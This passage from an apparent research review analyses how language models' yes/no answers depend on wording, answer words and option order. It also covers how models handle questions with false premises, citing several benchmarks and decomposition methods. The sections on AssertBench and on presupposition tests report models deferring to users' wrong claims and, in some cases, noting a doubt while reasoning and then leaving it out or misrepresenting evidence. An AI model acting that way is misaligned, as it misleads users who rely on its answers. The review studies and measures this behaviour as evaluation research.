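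Parikh tested whether the models saw no point in arguing with a decision the user had already made. On an earlier panel of 45 models, the user instead said "I'm leaning toward Willow", which leaves the decision open. Of the 17 models in that panel that resisted the tag, 15 agreed at least as often as they did with the neutral question. Replacing "right?" with "correct?" produced nearly the same effects, model by model (a correlation of 0.89). Parikh concludes that the models respond to the form of the request and not to what it reveals about the user. This seems the best reading, but the results can't show whether the models learned a surface cue or make some judgment that happens to coincide with tags.

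### Why the neutral question decides the sign

The wording of the neutral question strongly affects whether the models in Parikh's study seem to resist the tag "right?". The table shows the averages for three wordings, with the tags reworded to match.

| Neutral question | "Yes" to neutral | "Yes" to "right?" | "Yes" to "maybe?" | Tag effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Willow the better choice?" | 48% | 41% | 68% | −7.1 |
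| The same, after naming both options | 31% | 29% | 59% | −1.4 |
| "Should I go with Willow?" | 71% | 54% | 75% | −17.0 |

When the user names both options, many models answer "no" to each, apparently because they avoid ranking two matters of taste. Asking about only one, as in "Should I go with Willow?", gets more "yes" answers because either name can be good enough. Within a model, a wording that raises the share of "yes" answers to the neutral question by 10 points raises it by only about 6 when the question ends in "right?"

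That is enough to change the sign. If N is the neutral share of "yes" in percent, the averages roughly fit:

share of "yes" to "right?" = 12 + 0.6 × N

tag effect = 12 − 0.4 × N

The effect is zero when N is 30, negative above that and positive below it. For neutral shares of 31%, 48% and 71%, the formula gives effects of about 0, −7 and −16, close to the measured effects. The slope hardly changed when Parikh estimated the neutral share from half of the replies and the tag effect from the other half. This split matters because the neutral answers otherwise appear on both sides of the comparison, and random noise in them could alone produce a slope like this.

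Individual models show even larger swings. In the first wording, "right?" raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of "yes" by only 4 points, because the model already said "yes" to 91% of the neutral questions. After the user named both options, the neutral share fell to 56% and the tag raised it by 29 points. The tag made Claude Haiku 4.5 say "yes" less often. With "Should I go with...?", its share of "yes" fell from 59% to 8%. The tag seemed to have almost no effect when the user named both options, because the model said "yes" to only 2% of the neutral questions.

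The formula describes how answers change with the wording, not how models differ from one another. Within a single wording, models that answered "yes" more often to the neutral question were no more likely to resist the tag. The models also kept a similar ranking across wordings, so it makes sense to say that one model resists "right?" more than another, but much less sense to say that models in general resist it without giving the neutral question. Braun's comparison has the same weakness, because too many first-option answers to the neutral version make every other version look biased toward "no".

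Another limit of Parikh's test is that replies beginning with "no" aren't always disagreements. A person read 47 of the longer ones and judged 24 to be refusals or answers like "it depends". So a model that agrees less often when a question ends in "right?" may be declining to judge rather than telling the user that Willow is the wrong name.

### When the user is wrong about a fact

Agreeing with the user does no obvious harm in matters of taste. *AssertBench* (Lee and Chowdhary, 2025) examined what models do when there is a right answer. It took 2,000 facts that an existing dataset lists as supported by evidence and presented each to seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one version, the user wrote "I know that this statement is factually correct". In another, the user claimed to know that it was incorrect. The model had to explain its thinking briefly and then answer "AGREE" or "DISAGREE".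 In a neutral version, the user didn't know whether the statement was true.

Most of the models moved toward the user's view, whereas a model with a consistent view would agree with one user and disagree with the other. OpenAI's o3-mini changed the most among the reported examples. Its accuracy rose by over 35% from the neutral version when the user was right and fell by nearly 30% when the user was wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception, since its accuracy rose in both cases. Lee and Chowdhary suggest that any opinion from the user prompted it to reconsider its answer. A constant preference for "AGREE" or "DISAGREE" can't explain both increases, because the right answers to the two users were opposite.

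Before hearing the user's opinion, o3-mini was also more confident about the facts on which it later held its position (about 89% on average) than about the others (about 71%). This is what you would expect if the user's claim pushes the model in one direction and only strong evidence can overcome that push, much as a starting lean toward one answer matters most on close questions. Five other models showed a weaker version of this pattern, and GPT-4o mini showed the reverse.

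More strangely, six of the seven models were steadier on facts they had got wrong in the neutral version. Lee and Chowdhary say the model "doesn't know" these facts and compare the result to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little knowledge are overconfident. The comparison is doubtful because every statement was true, so a model that got one wrong had called it false. That could reflect a firm but mistaken belief rather than ignorance, and a model would naturally keep such a belief.

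The lack of false statements in AssertBench also limits what its main results show. A model with an extreme truth bias would call every statement true whatever the user claimed, and it would get a perfect score for independence. Nor can the benchmark measure how often models accept a falsehood because a user asserts it, which is probably the more common problem in practice.

### Agreement with the asker or a preference for a word

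Parikh comes closest to separating these two causes. Asking about both options cancels out any constant preference for "yes", and the version with letters shows how much of the remaining effect depends on the word "yes" itself. But because the choices have no right answer, the study can't show a model abandoning a correct answer in order to agree.

Lee and Chowdhary can show that, but in their test "AGREE" always means siding with the user, so a model that favors that word would look the same as one that defers to people. Having the models answer "true" or "false" in all three versions would have distinguished the two.

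Most of Hasan and colleagues' questions express no opinion, so a lean toward "yes" or "no" can't be agreement with a person. The exceptions are the forms with "not", which can suggest the answer the asker expects. Braun's "agree" and "disagree" versions could in principle distinguish a preference for a word from agreement with an opinion, since "yes" means opposite things in the two, but only if the model understands "disagree". Tjuatja and colleagues had no plain yes/no version of their poll questions, so their results can't separate the effect of asking for agreement from the effect of including the word "yes".

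## Separating word, position and verdict in a yes/no answer

A preference for one answer word can also change the advice people get when they ask a language model what they ought to do. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models' answers to realistic moral dilemmas with people's. Most of the models, unlike people, leaned toward "no", so rewording a question could reverse a model's advice.

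In the first of four studies, 285 people from a representative US sample and four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 problems. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes 13 of them as moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, as when a drought makes it necessary to save water. On the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, more strongly than people did.

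Omission bias is a preference for letting harm happen over causing it. It is easy to confuse with a lean toward "no", because "no" often means doing nothing. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. When the question is "Do you leave the meeting to go and help?", both biases favor "no". When it is "Do you stay in the meeting rather than help?", omission bias favors "yes", while a lean toward "no" still favors "no".

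The models had both biases. In the second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues compared logically equivalent wordings of the dilemmas. In the third, with 491 people, they used everyday conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. 404 Media reports that the average gap between "yes" and "no" on these conflicts was 4.6 percentage points for people and 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. Omission bias had a larger effect on questions about helping others. The models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it meant acting, and 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before. People chose it about half the time in either case.

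To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot version, and Centaur, which was trained on data from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, only the chatbot version showed the two biases, and Cheung and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning for chatbot use is the likely source. This seems to conflict with Bhatt and Ivanova's finding that instruction tuning usually reduced yes/no bias. But Bhatt and Ivanova's questions had right answers, and a chatbot trained to discourage wrongdoing might learn to say "no" to moral questions in particular, though three versions of one model aren't enough to tell whether this explains the difference.

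### Three preferences in one "yes"

Asking the question in reverse shows that something besides the moral issue affects the answer, but it doesn't identify the cause. When a prompt ends with "Answer ONLY with yes or no", the reply "yes" is an affirmative verdict, a particular word, and the first option listed, so a preference for any of the three produces the same reply.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that just replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change models' moral judgments. They argue that earlier conclusions about these judgments don't hold up.

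In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang of Princeton University tries to measure the three preferences separately. Huang used 20 of Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas, in which an action has good overall consequences but breaks a moral rule, or the reverse. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered them with various reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million replies. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because several models often refused to discuss the two about a vet.

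Each question came in two versions that differed by one word: "Do you APPROVE...?" and "Do you OPPOSE...?" Suppose that p(+) is the share of replies in favor of the cost-benefit option when "yes" expresses that view, and p(−) is the share in favor of the same option when "no" expresses it. Then:

stance: z = p(+) + p(−) − 1

bias: b = p(+) − p(−)

A model that always favors the cost-benefit option has a stance z of +1 and a bias b of 0. A model with a p(+) of 0.2 and a p(−) of 0.8 has a stance of 0.2 + 0.8 − 1 = 0 and a bias of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. It says "yes" 20% of the time whether it is asked about approving or opposing the action. A researcher who asked only the "approve" question would conclude that the model mostly opposed the action, while one who asked only the "oppose" question would conclude that the model mostly favored it.

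For such a pair of questions, b equals Bhatt and Ivanova's bias score. This score still combines the three preferences, so Huang also reversed the printed order of the options, from "yes or no" to "no or yes". If w is the preference for answering "yes" and q is the preference for whichever option comes first, the bias is w + q with "yes" first and w − q with "no" first. The average of these two biases is w, and half their difference is q, as in Dong and colleagues' calculation.

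Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off is an extreme case. Its bias with "yes" first was −0.91, which means that it said "yes" to fewer than 5% of the questions, averaged over the two verbs. The word contributed −0.70 and the position −0.21. The negative q is a preference for the last option, so both preferences favored "no" in the usual order. These numbers imply a bias of about −0.49 with "no" first. Even a study that asked every question in reverse would therefore have reported a bias nearly twice as large with one printed order as with the other. The older PaLM and GPT-3.5 instead favored whichever option came first.

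The exact size of Sonnet 4.5's bias is uncertain because Huang's calculation requires a usable reply to every version of a question, and only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of replies were complete. The direction is much more certain, because a bias this close to the minimum of −1 allows few exceptions.

### Replacing "yes" and "no" with letters

Changing the printed order can't separate the word "yes" from the affirmative verdict, because "yes" always expresses that verdict. Huang therefore repeated the questions with neutral labels, as in "'A' for yes or 'B' for no", and swapped both the meaning of the letters and the order of the options. Suppose a model has a preference of v for the affirmative verdict, a for the letter A and q for the first option. If these preferences simply add up, the four arrangements give:

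| Options as printed | Bias toward the affirmative verdict |
|---|---|
| A = yes, B = no | v + a + q |
| B = no, A = yes | v + a − q |
| B = yes, A = no | v − a + q |
| A = no, B = yes | v − a − q |

Averaging cancels the preferences for a letter and a position, leaving v, the verdict attachment. The eight versions include each of the four arrangements with both "approve" and "oppose", so the model's moral stance cancels too.

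Models like Sonnet 4.5 leaned heavily toward "no", but this lean shrank sharply when letters or other arbitrary labels replaced "yes" and "no". This is good evidence that the lean was toward the word "no" and not toward a negative verdict, although for Sonnet 4.5 the comparison with the letters A and B includes only 11 dilemmas.

GPT-5.6 Luna showed the opposite pattern. With reasoning off, it looked nearly unbiased on ordinary yes/no questions (−0.08) but had a verdict attachment of +0.42 when it answered with letters. For a model with no moral stance, +0.42 would mean choosing the letter for "yes" 71% of the time, whether the question was if it approved of an action or if it opposed that action. Huang found the attachment in all 15 combinations of five label pairs and three reasoning settings, with values from +0.16 to +0.42.

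Reversing the question can't reveal this, because it changes only which moral view "yes" expresses. "Yes" is affirmative in both versions, so a preference for affirming can cancel out an aversion to the word "yes" in both. If Luna's preferences simply added up, the word and its position would have to contribute about −0.50 to bring +0.42 down to −0.08. But this sum is only a possible explanation, because Luna may also answer differently when it has to translate its verdict into a letter.

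Dong and colleagues' results are ambiguous in the same way. The preference for "No" that they calculated from reversed questions about software tools could be a preference for the word, for a negative verdict, or for both.

A further test in Huang's supplement gives a strong reason to be cautious about the +0.42. Huang replaced the whole question instead of only the verb, so that "yes" supported one course of action in one version and the alternative in the other. Luna's verdict attachment shrank to between +0.07 and +0.13, and the margins of error included zero. The original calculation assumes that "approve" and "oppose" are exact opposites, and Luna may not have treated them that way. The +0.42 is still a problem for anyone who uses those two verbs to check a model for bias, but it isn't evidence that Luna generally prefers to say that things are so.

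Huang reports 276 preferences across all 23 configurations, and 139 have a 95% interval that excludes zero. About 14 would be expected by chance. After a stricter correction, and ignoring effects of 0.05 or less, 20 configurations still had at least one bias. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, so a strong bias isn't inevitable in current models.

These margins of error are probably too narrow, because each estimate depends on at most 18 dilemmas. In Huang's simulation, the 95% intervals contained the true value only about 90% of the time on average. This matters for the many small effects but hardly for the largest ones. It also matters which version of the paper a citation refers to, because Huang first submitted it on July 8, 2026, and collected the data for 22 of the 23 configurations after that date.

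### Why undecided models look most biased

A preference for a word matters most when the model is close to undecided, on moral dilemmas as on factual questions. To measure the strength of a model's view without asking for a "yes" or "no", Huang had it rate how acceptable each option was, for example from 0 to 10. The average θ over 24 versions of the rating question runs from −1 (strongly for the moral rule) to +1 (strongly for the cost-benefit option).

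The average is necessary because the ratings also depend on the wording. In the median configuration, 9.8% of the variation in a dilemma's ratings came from random differences between repeated replies, and the rest came from the form of the question. Asking the same question ten times therefore does little to remove the effect of its wording.

Huang then fitted a curve that relates the ratings to the yes/no answers:

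p(±) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here m is the amount by which the answer format shifts the model toward "yes" (or toward "no", if m is negative), and s describes how gradually the model's answers change as its ratings change. When s is small, even a slight preference in the ratings produces nearly the same answer every time.

In a hypothetical model, m is −0.2 and s is 0.2. On a dilemma where θ is 0, p(+) is 0.27 and p(−) is 0.73, so the bias is −0.46. On a dilemma where θ is 0.8, they are 0.95 and 0.99, so the bias is −0.04. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but in the second it leans so strongly to one side that the format hardly affects the answer.

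A bias near zero can therefore mean several things. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning seems to resist the effect of the answer word, because it was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and its m was still only −0.03. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and on those the curve suggests that a preference for "no" and a preference for the first option counteracted each other. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning effort answered so firmly (an s of 0.03) that Huang couldn't determine how susceptible it was.

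This also limits comparisons between studies. A model could look consistent on easy moral questions and contradict itself on harder ones, even though its preferences had not changed.

### What reasoning removes

Reasoning reduced some of the largest biases. On matched questions, it moved the apparent bias toward zero by 0.70 in Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 in Opus 5. These comparisons are better than Barkett and colleagues', which paired different models, because here each model serves as its own baseline.

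However, a reasoning setting doesn't guarantee that a model will reason. Huang counted the tokens the models generated before answering. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of its replies, and Sonnet 5 produced none in 99.1%. With a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 typically used seven. A study that compared these settings with "reasoning off" would find little difference and might wrongly conclude that reasoning has no effect.

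At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6 typically used 656 tokens, and its preference for the last option shrank from −0.13 to −0.02, but its preference for a particular answer word did not clearly change. Huang's strict scoring rule could extract an answer from only 65% of the replies because many had unexpected formatting around the answer. A looser rule recovered almost all the rest and gave the same pattern.

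The GPT models responded less predictably:

| Model and measure | No reasoning | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, apparent bias | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, verdict attachment | +0.42 | +0.32 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, apparent bias | +0.01 | +0.19 | +0.11 |

Luna's verdict attachment fell by almost half while its apparent bias stayed the same, so a researcher who only reversed the question would have missed the improvement. GPT-5.4 mini was more biased toward "yes" at low effort than without reasoning. Song and colleagues also found that asking for step-by-step reasoning could increase bias, but toward "no".

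It isn't clear why reasoning helps with position but not always with the word. Perhaps a model that has written out an argument is less likely to be influenced by the order of the options, which it read hundreds of tokens earlier, but it still has to answer with one of the same two words. Huang's data cover only the answers, so they can't test this explanation.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

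If the answer word causes the problem, a researcher can ask an open question instead. Huang gave models the same dilemmas, asked "What would you do?", and told them to name a single course of action and not to reply with "yes", "no" or a letter. A second model then read each reply and recorded which option, if either, the reply supported.

Models rarely avoided committing to an answer, although these conditions made it easy to do so. Judges from two model families classified 97.5% of 23,035 replies from 21 configurations as clearly supporting one option. The two families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both had scored. All 159 disagreements were about whether a reply had committed to anything, and the judges never picked opposite options in the 22,471 cases where both found a commitment. Changing the order or the labels of the options in the judges' prompts didn't reverse any of these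 classifications.

Such high agreement is believable because the judges' task was easy. They had to recognize which option a reply supported, whereas the lenient judges in *Beyond Consensus* had to decide whether feedback on a program was correct. The judges could still have made the same errors. Huang checked difficult cases without seeing their decisions, but that was one person's reading, and one judge family came from the same company as several of the tested models.

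The free-text decisions also matched the models' ratings, with a correlation across dilemmas of 0.87 for the median configuration. But the stance calculated from the balanced yes/no questions agreed equally well with the free-text decisions, so reversing and reordering those questions often enough seems to give much the same result. Free text is still more practical, because a company that needs one decision from a model can't ask the question in eight versions and average the answers, but it can have another model read a single reply. A person could handle replies that don't clearly commit to a decision.

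Free text removes only the biases that come from the answer format. Omission bias would probably remain, since it depends on which option in the story counts as doing nothing. Because moral dilemmas have no agreed right answers, Huang's results can't show whether free text would make a model more accurate on factual questions. Free text might help a model that can recognize a true statement but tends to answer "no", but a model that missed the wrong name in the Snow White statement would presumably repeat the mistake in a full sentence.

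## Questions and statements with one fact changed

If a model's reply stays the same after someone changes one fact in a question, the model may have missed the change, never learned the original fact, or answered the question the user probably meant to ask. Many published tests can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Building the items

A database of facts makes it easy to produce altered questions in bulk. Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, stores many facts as a relation between two things, such as a mother and her child. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) describes a set called Syn-QA², whose makers replaced one of the two things in such a relation to produce questions like "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?"

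Someone still has to check that the new version is false. If you replace "Marie Curie" with "Albert Einstein" in "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize", the statement stays true. A swap can also make the error too obvious. A model could reject a question that names Anne Frank as Goethe's mother without knowing who his mother was, because Goethe was born 180 years before Anne Frank. Similarly, nobody in the Moses experiments missed the error when the name was changed to "Nixon".

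People can write subtler items. For *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) hired assistants who didn't know the hypothesis to write 50 questions, each with a hidden error. One is "Where on their bodies do whales have their gills?" Another is about which artist designed the Sagrada Familia church "located in Madrid", though the church is in Barcelona.

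A researcher can also vary how close the wrong word is to the right one. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) describes such a test of ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open chatbot, using 54 sentences from an earlier study of people. The correct version of one question begins "Snoopy is a black and white dog" and asks for the name of the comic strip. The altered versions replace "dog" with "cat", which is close in meaning, or "mouse", which is less close. The models could answer the question or reply "wrong". A model that matches meanings loosely should reply "wrong" more often to "mouse" than to "cat", while a model that ignores the word should respond the same way to all three versions.

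### Noticing, correcting and going along

A user might write, "The First World War began in 1915. How many years later did the Second World War begin?" A model could point out that the war began in 1914. It could also answer "25", which uses the correct date without mentioning the error, or "24", which uses the false date.

The changed date in this question affects the answer, so the answer shows which date the model used. In the Moses question, a model could answer "two" because it silently read "Noah" or because it accepted Moses. True/false items have the same problem. If a model calls the Snow White statement true, that one word doesn't show whether it accepted Snow White or answered as if the name were Sleeping Beauty.

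*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes these outcomes in its scoring. Unlike in the tests above, the altered word is in the model's own unfinished reply. Model judges assess separately whether the rest of the reply mentions the odd word and whether it still gives the right answer. A reply that gives the right answer without mentioning the word is a silent correction. The same two judgments would work for altered questions.

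Other scoring schemes penalize silent corrections. Wang and colleagues had a model grade replies to false-premise questions from 1 to 5, and a reply had to state clearly that the premise was false to get a 4 or 5. This rule is reasonable for medical questions, where a user who never learns about the error may act on it later, but it may be too strict for casual conversation. Hagendorff and colleagues point out that people often let small mistakes pass to keep a conversation going, and that constant corrections would disrupt it.

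### Counting misses only on known facts

A model that doesn't know where the Sagrada Familia is can't notice that "Madrid" is wrong. The remedy is to ask for the fact directly in a new conversation ("Where is the Sagrada Familia?") and then count misses only among the facts that the model knows:

miss rate = misses on known facts / number of known facts

The correction can reverse a comparison between two models, as in this invented example:

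| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Altered questions | 100 | 100 |
| Answers that go along with the error | 40 | 30 |
| Facts the model knows when asked directly | 60 | 95 |
| Answers that go along, known facts only | 6 | 28 |
| Miss rate on known facts | 10% | 29% |

Model A is much better than model B at detecting changes to facts it has learned. Model B makes fewer errors across all 100 questions, but most of model A's errors involve facts it hasn't learned.

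The direct question should be open-ended, because a true/false question would bring back the bias toward one answer that the researcher is trying to exclude. It is also better to ask the question more than once, since a single right answer may be a lucky guess.

Hagendorff and colleagues used this control. Whenever a model gave the tempting answer to an altered question, they asked it for the underlying fact in a fresh session. If it couldn't give the fact, they moved its original answer to a separate category, which also included nonsensical replies. GPT-3 (the davinci-003 version) still accepted 72% of the errors and caught only 18%. Excluding the remaining 10%, it accepted 36 of 45 errors, or 80%. ChatGPT caught 74% with GPT-3.5 and 88% with GPT-4.

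People went along with 64% of the errors and caught 26%. They don't seem to have received the follow-up question, so they may have gone along with some errors because they didn't know the correct fact, and the comparison somewhat favors the models. A more serious weakness is that all 50 questions contained an error, so a model that objected to every question would have scored 100%.

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) notes that early or smaller models often answered "Two" to the original Moses question, apparently by matching it to a familiar pattern. The original question is now a poor test of newer models because so many published texts explain the trick.

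The known-fact control is harder to apply to research agents, which search the web in many steps before they answer. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 25 difficult questions that had an answer and 25 that had none because a condition, such as a date, had been changed. The correct response to an altered question was to report that it had no answer. Each agent tried every question twice and got credit if at least one attempt was correct.

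The last column of the table shows the lowest rate at which each agent could have replied "no answer" to the answerable questions, given the reported figures. It is calculated from the agent's overall rate of "no answer" replies.

| Agent | Answerable questions, correct | Altered questions, "no answer" | Answerable questions, "no answer" (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 12% | 0% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 28% | 16% |
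| Perplexity | 16% | 32% | 52% |
| Qwen | 0% | 72% | 48% |
| Grok | 24% | 8% | 12% |
| Salesforce | 0% | 80% | 80% |

Salesforce's agent caught the most altered questions only because it gave up on most questions of both kinds, altered and answerable. Zhan and colleagues conclude that only the OpenAI and Perplexity agents could distinguish the two kinds, but Perplexity's agent apparently gave up more often on the answerable questions. Only OpenAI's and Qwen's agents may have given up more often on the altered ones, and with 25 questions of each kind, even those differences could be due to chance.

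The agents also answered at most 28% of the unaltered questions correctly. An agent that can't answer the original question has little chance of noticing that the altered version has no answer, so these results measure search ability at least as much as attention to detail.

### False-premise benchmarks

FalseQA, CREPE and (QA)², three widely used collections of false-premise questions, date from 2023. Wang and colleagues report that the questions in (QA)² came from real searches, including "Where was the Titanic built Southampton" (it was built in Belfast). The questions in CREPE came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and 25% of them had a false premise. FalseQA was used to train models as well as to test them. These collections showed that the problem exists, but the first results on them came from models that are now several generations old.

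More recently, Ermakova, Firsov and Kamps (2026), in *Confirmation, Framing, and Position Biases in LLM Responses*, tested open models from the Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, OLMo and Llama families and concluded that they still tend to reinforce premises in users' questions. They also found that positive or negative wording could change a model's conclusions, so it is important to keep the rest of the wording the same when changing a fact.

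Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) ran the largest of the recent tests in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*. They turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five requests that assumed the claim more and more strongly: a neutral question, one that expressed a tentative belief, one that took the claim for granted, a request for an article supporting it, and a demand for such an article with evidence. A language model then classified each reply as agreeing with the claim, disagreeing or neutral.

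With reasoning on, the six models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, averaged over all five requests, and 37% to 70% for the most forceful request. All six were more accurate on true claims than on false ones, by 3 to 17 percentage points.

These figures aren't rates of missed details, because the averages include the neutral question, which assumes nothing, and some of the false claims were probably unfamiliar to the models. About 80% of the claims came from a game that rewarded players for writing deceptive ones. A model that writes a one-sided article on request may also be following the instruction without treating the claim as true, although the article could still mislead someone.

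Models fail in the same way on medical questions, where it matters more. For *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three cancer specialists review models' answers to questions from real patients. The answers were generally accurate, but the models often failed to address a false belief behind the question. Zhu and colleagues then built a larger test from common myths about cancer. A model generated the questions and physicians checked them.

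A benchmark made up mostly of false premises can reward models for objecting too much. Wang and colleagues tested several ways of making models check premises, along with sound questions, and found that methods that did better on false premises tended to do worse on sound ones. They also read 100 real questions from a collection of chatbot conversations and found a false premise in only about 13%. If V_F is a model's score on false-premise questions and V_T its score on sound ones, the expected score in ordinary use is:

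expected score = 0.13 × V_F + 0.87 × V_T

A method that loses 0.1 points on sound questions would have to gain about 0.67 points on false-premise questions to make up for it. None of the special methods did well enough, so simply asking the model to answer the question gave the best expected score. The 13% share of false-premise questions is a rough estimate, but Wang and colleagues expect false premises to be more common in fields like medicine. The formula also gives both kinds of error equal weight, although a needless correction usually harms a patient less than advice based on a myth.

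### Misleading material earlier in a conversation

A false detail can also appear before the question. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni, 2026) tested three small models on 999 BoolQ questions, asked either alone or at the end of conversations of up to 21 turns. The models could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Some conversations contained made-up terms, and others also pushed the model toward the wrong answer. The BoolQ questions kept their original facts, so the study tests whether models resist misleading context, not whether they notice a changed detail.

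Qwen2.5 7B was the only model whose accuracy fell as the misleading conversations grew longer. The decline was small, and the model also said "I don't know" less often. Phi-4-mini said "I don't know" much more often in misleading conversations, which is safer.

It's hard to tell what the models knew to begin with. Without any conversation, Phi-4-mini got 61% of the questions right, about what a program that always said "yes" would get if these questions kept BoolQ's usual mix of answers. DeepSeek 7B got 14% right and 44% wrong, and answered "I don't know" to the rest. When it did give a yes or no answer, it was right only about a quarter of the time. A program that always said "no" should do better, so the model may have misunderstood the format, or the scoring may have misread its replies.

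Neergaard and colleagues don't report results separately for "yes" and "no" questions. The misleading conversations pushed toward the wrong answer, whether that was "yes" or "no", so separate results would show whether Qwen2.5 followed the misleading material or just shifted toward one answer.

### Altered database queries

Models do much better when their task is to look for errors. Pusch, Courtiol and Conrad (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering*, gave five models 90 short queries for a film database, written in the query language Cypher. The researchers had planted a fault in 75 of the queries. In one, an actor "EATS" a movie instead of acting in it. The models had to explain each query and flag any problems.

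| Model | Faulty queries flagged | Correct queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek reasoner | 89% | 0% |
| o1-preview | 88% | 7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85% | 33% |
| o3-mini | 77% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 68% | 47% |

Three of the five models caught more than 80% of the faults. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1-preview caught almost the same share of faults, but Claude also flagged five of the 15 correct queries, while o1-preview flagged only one. Because there were so few correct queries, the false-alarm rates are very uncertain.

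The task was easier than an ordinary conversation because the prompt included an instruction to look for errors and listed several kinds, including reversed relationships and nonsensical names. Someone who asks a question with a false premise gives no such warning. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the better results don't come from newer models.

### Why models miss a change

Partial matching, the leading explanation of the Moses illusion in people, predicts that a model will miss a wrong word more often when it resembles the right one. The database study offers some support. All five models flagged the nonsensical names, but when Pusch and colleagues removed the label that gives an item's type and gave the item a misleading name, only Claude 3.7 Sonnet caught more than half of the faults (79%).

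The hints in the prompt don't fully explain this difference. The prompt mentioned reversed relationships, and three of the models still missed some of them. It didn't mention contradictory conditions, such as a film released both before and after 2020, but every model flagged those. But only three queries had contradictory conditions, and the two kinds of fault differed in other ways besides how closely they resembled the correct version. The Snoopy sentences test partial matching better because only one word changes.

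Models may also agree with a claim because the question assumes it. Sathyanathan and colleagues found that agreement rose as requests assumed the claim more strongly, whether the claim was true or false. The models seem to have become more willing to go along with the user, because if they had become worse at telling true claims from false ones, they should have agreed less with the true ones.

The models' written reasoning suggests that in some of these errors the model raised a doubt and then left it out of its answer, which is a different problem from never noticing the error. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which two models had supported a false claim. In 57% of them, the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning. The researchers also report that in 43% of cases the model selected supporting information, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts.

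Models may also miss a false premise because the question is about something else. In "Which artist designed the Sagrada Familia, located in Madrid?", the answer doesn't depend on the location. The known-fact control supports this explanation, since GPT-3 could name the right city or other missing fact when asked only for that. An instruction to check for invalid assumptions raised the share of errors it caught from 18% to 54%, so in many cases it had the knowledge but didn't apply it. As before, the test included no sound questions, so it can't show whether GPT-3 also objected more often when nothing was wrong.

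Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked models about political facts both directly and through loaded questions that presupposed misinformation. This let them relate the models' responses to the models' knowledge of the facts. They report that models had considerable difficulty rejecting the false beliefs in the loaded questions.

Models may hold some of the information that their answers miss. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested ten models whose training data included Dutch text, using short passages from three experiments with people. The passages can seem coherent to readers who lose track of who did what, and the models showed signs of the same illusion. Yet simple classifiers could extract information about coherence from the models' internal activity. This fits Laubrock's finding that a model can represent whether a statement is true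 without using that information in its answer.

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues introduced FAITH, a method for finding attention heads that contribute to errors on false-premise questions. According to Wang and colleagues, switching off these heads improves accuracy on such questions. Switching off heads found with one task also helped with others, so Wang and colleagues reused the ones that Yuan and colleagues had identified with questions about films. If the same heads matter across topics, the errors probably have a more general cause than gaps in the model's knowledge of films.

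But switching off a head could improve accuracy on false premises by making the model object more often, rather than by making it better at noticing errors. Similarly, when Yu and colleagues retrained attention heads, they mostly replaced one bias with another on mathematics problems. A convincing test would show that the model catches more errors with the heads switched off but doesn't object to more sound questions.

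### When a lean and a missed detail combine

A model that tends to answer "false" can look attentive in a true/false test. Wang and colleagues extracted the premises from the questions and had models label each premise "true" or "false". The table shows the results for Syn-QA², where each false premise has one changed name, when models had no extra passages to consult. Both d′ (how well the model distinguishes true from false) and c (its bias toward one answer, with positive values favoring "false") were calculated from the reported percentages.

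| Model | False premises called false | True premises called true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 98.0% | 9.0% | 0.71 | +1.70 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 96.3% | 15.0% | 0.75 | +1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 22.7% | 1.00 | +1.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% | 26.0% | 0.78 | +1.04 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3% | 74.0% | 2.07 | +0.39 |

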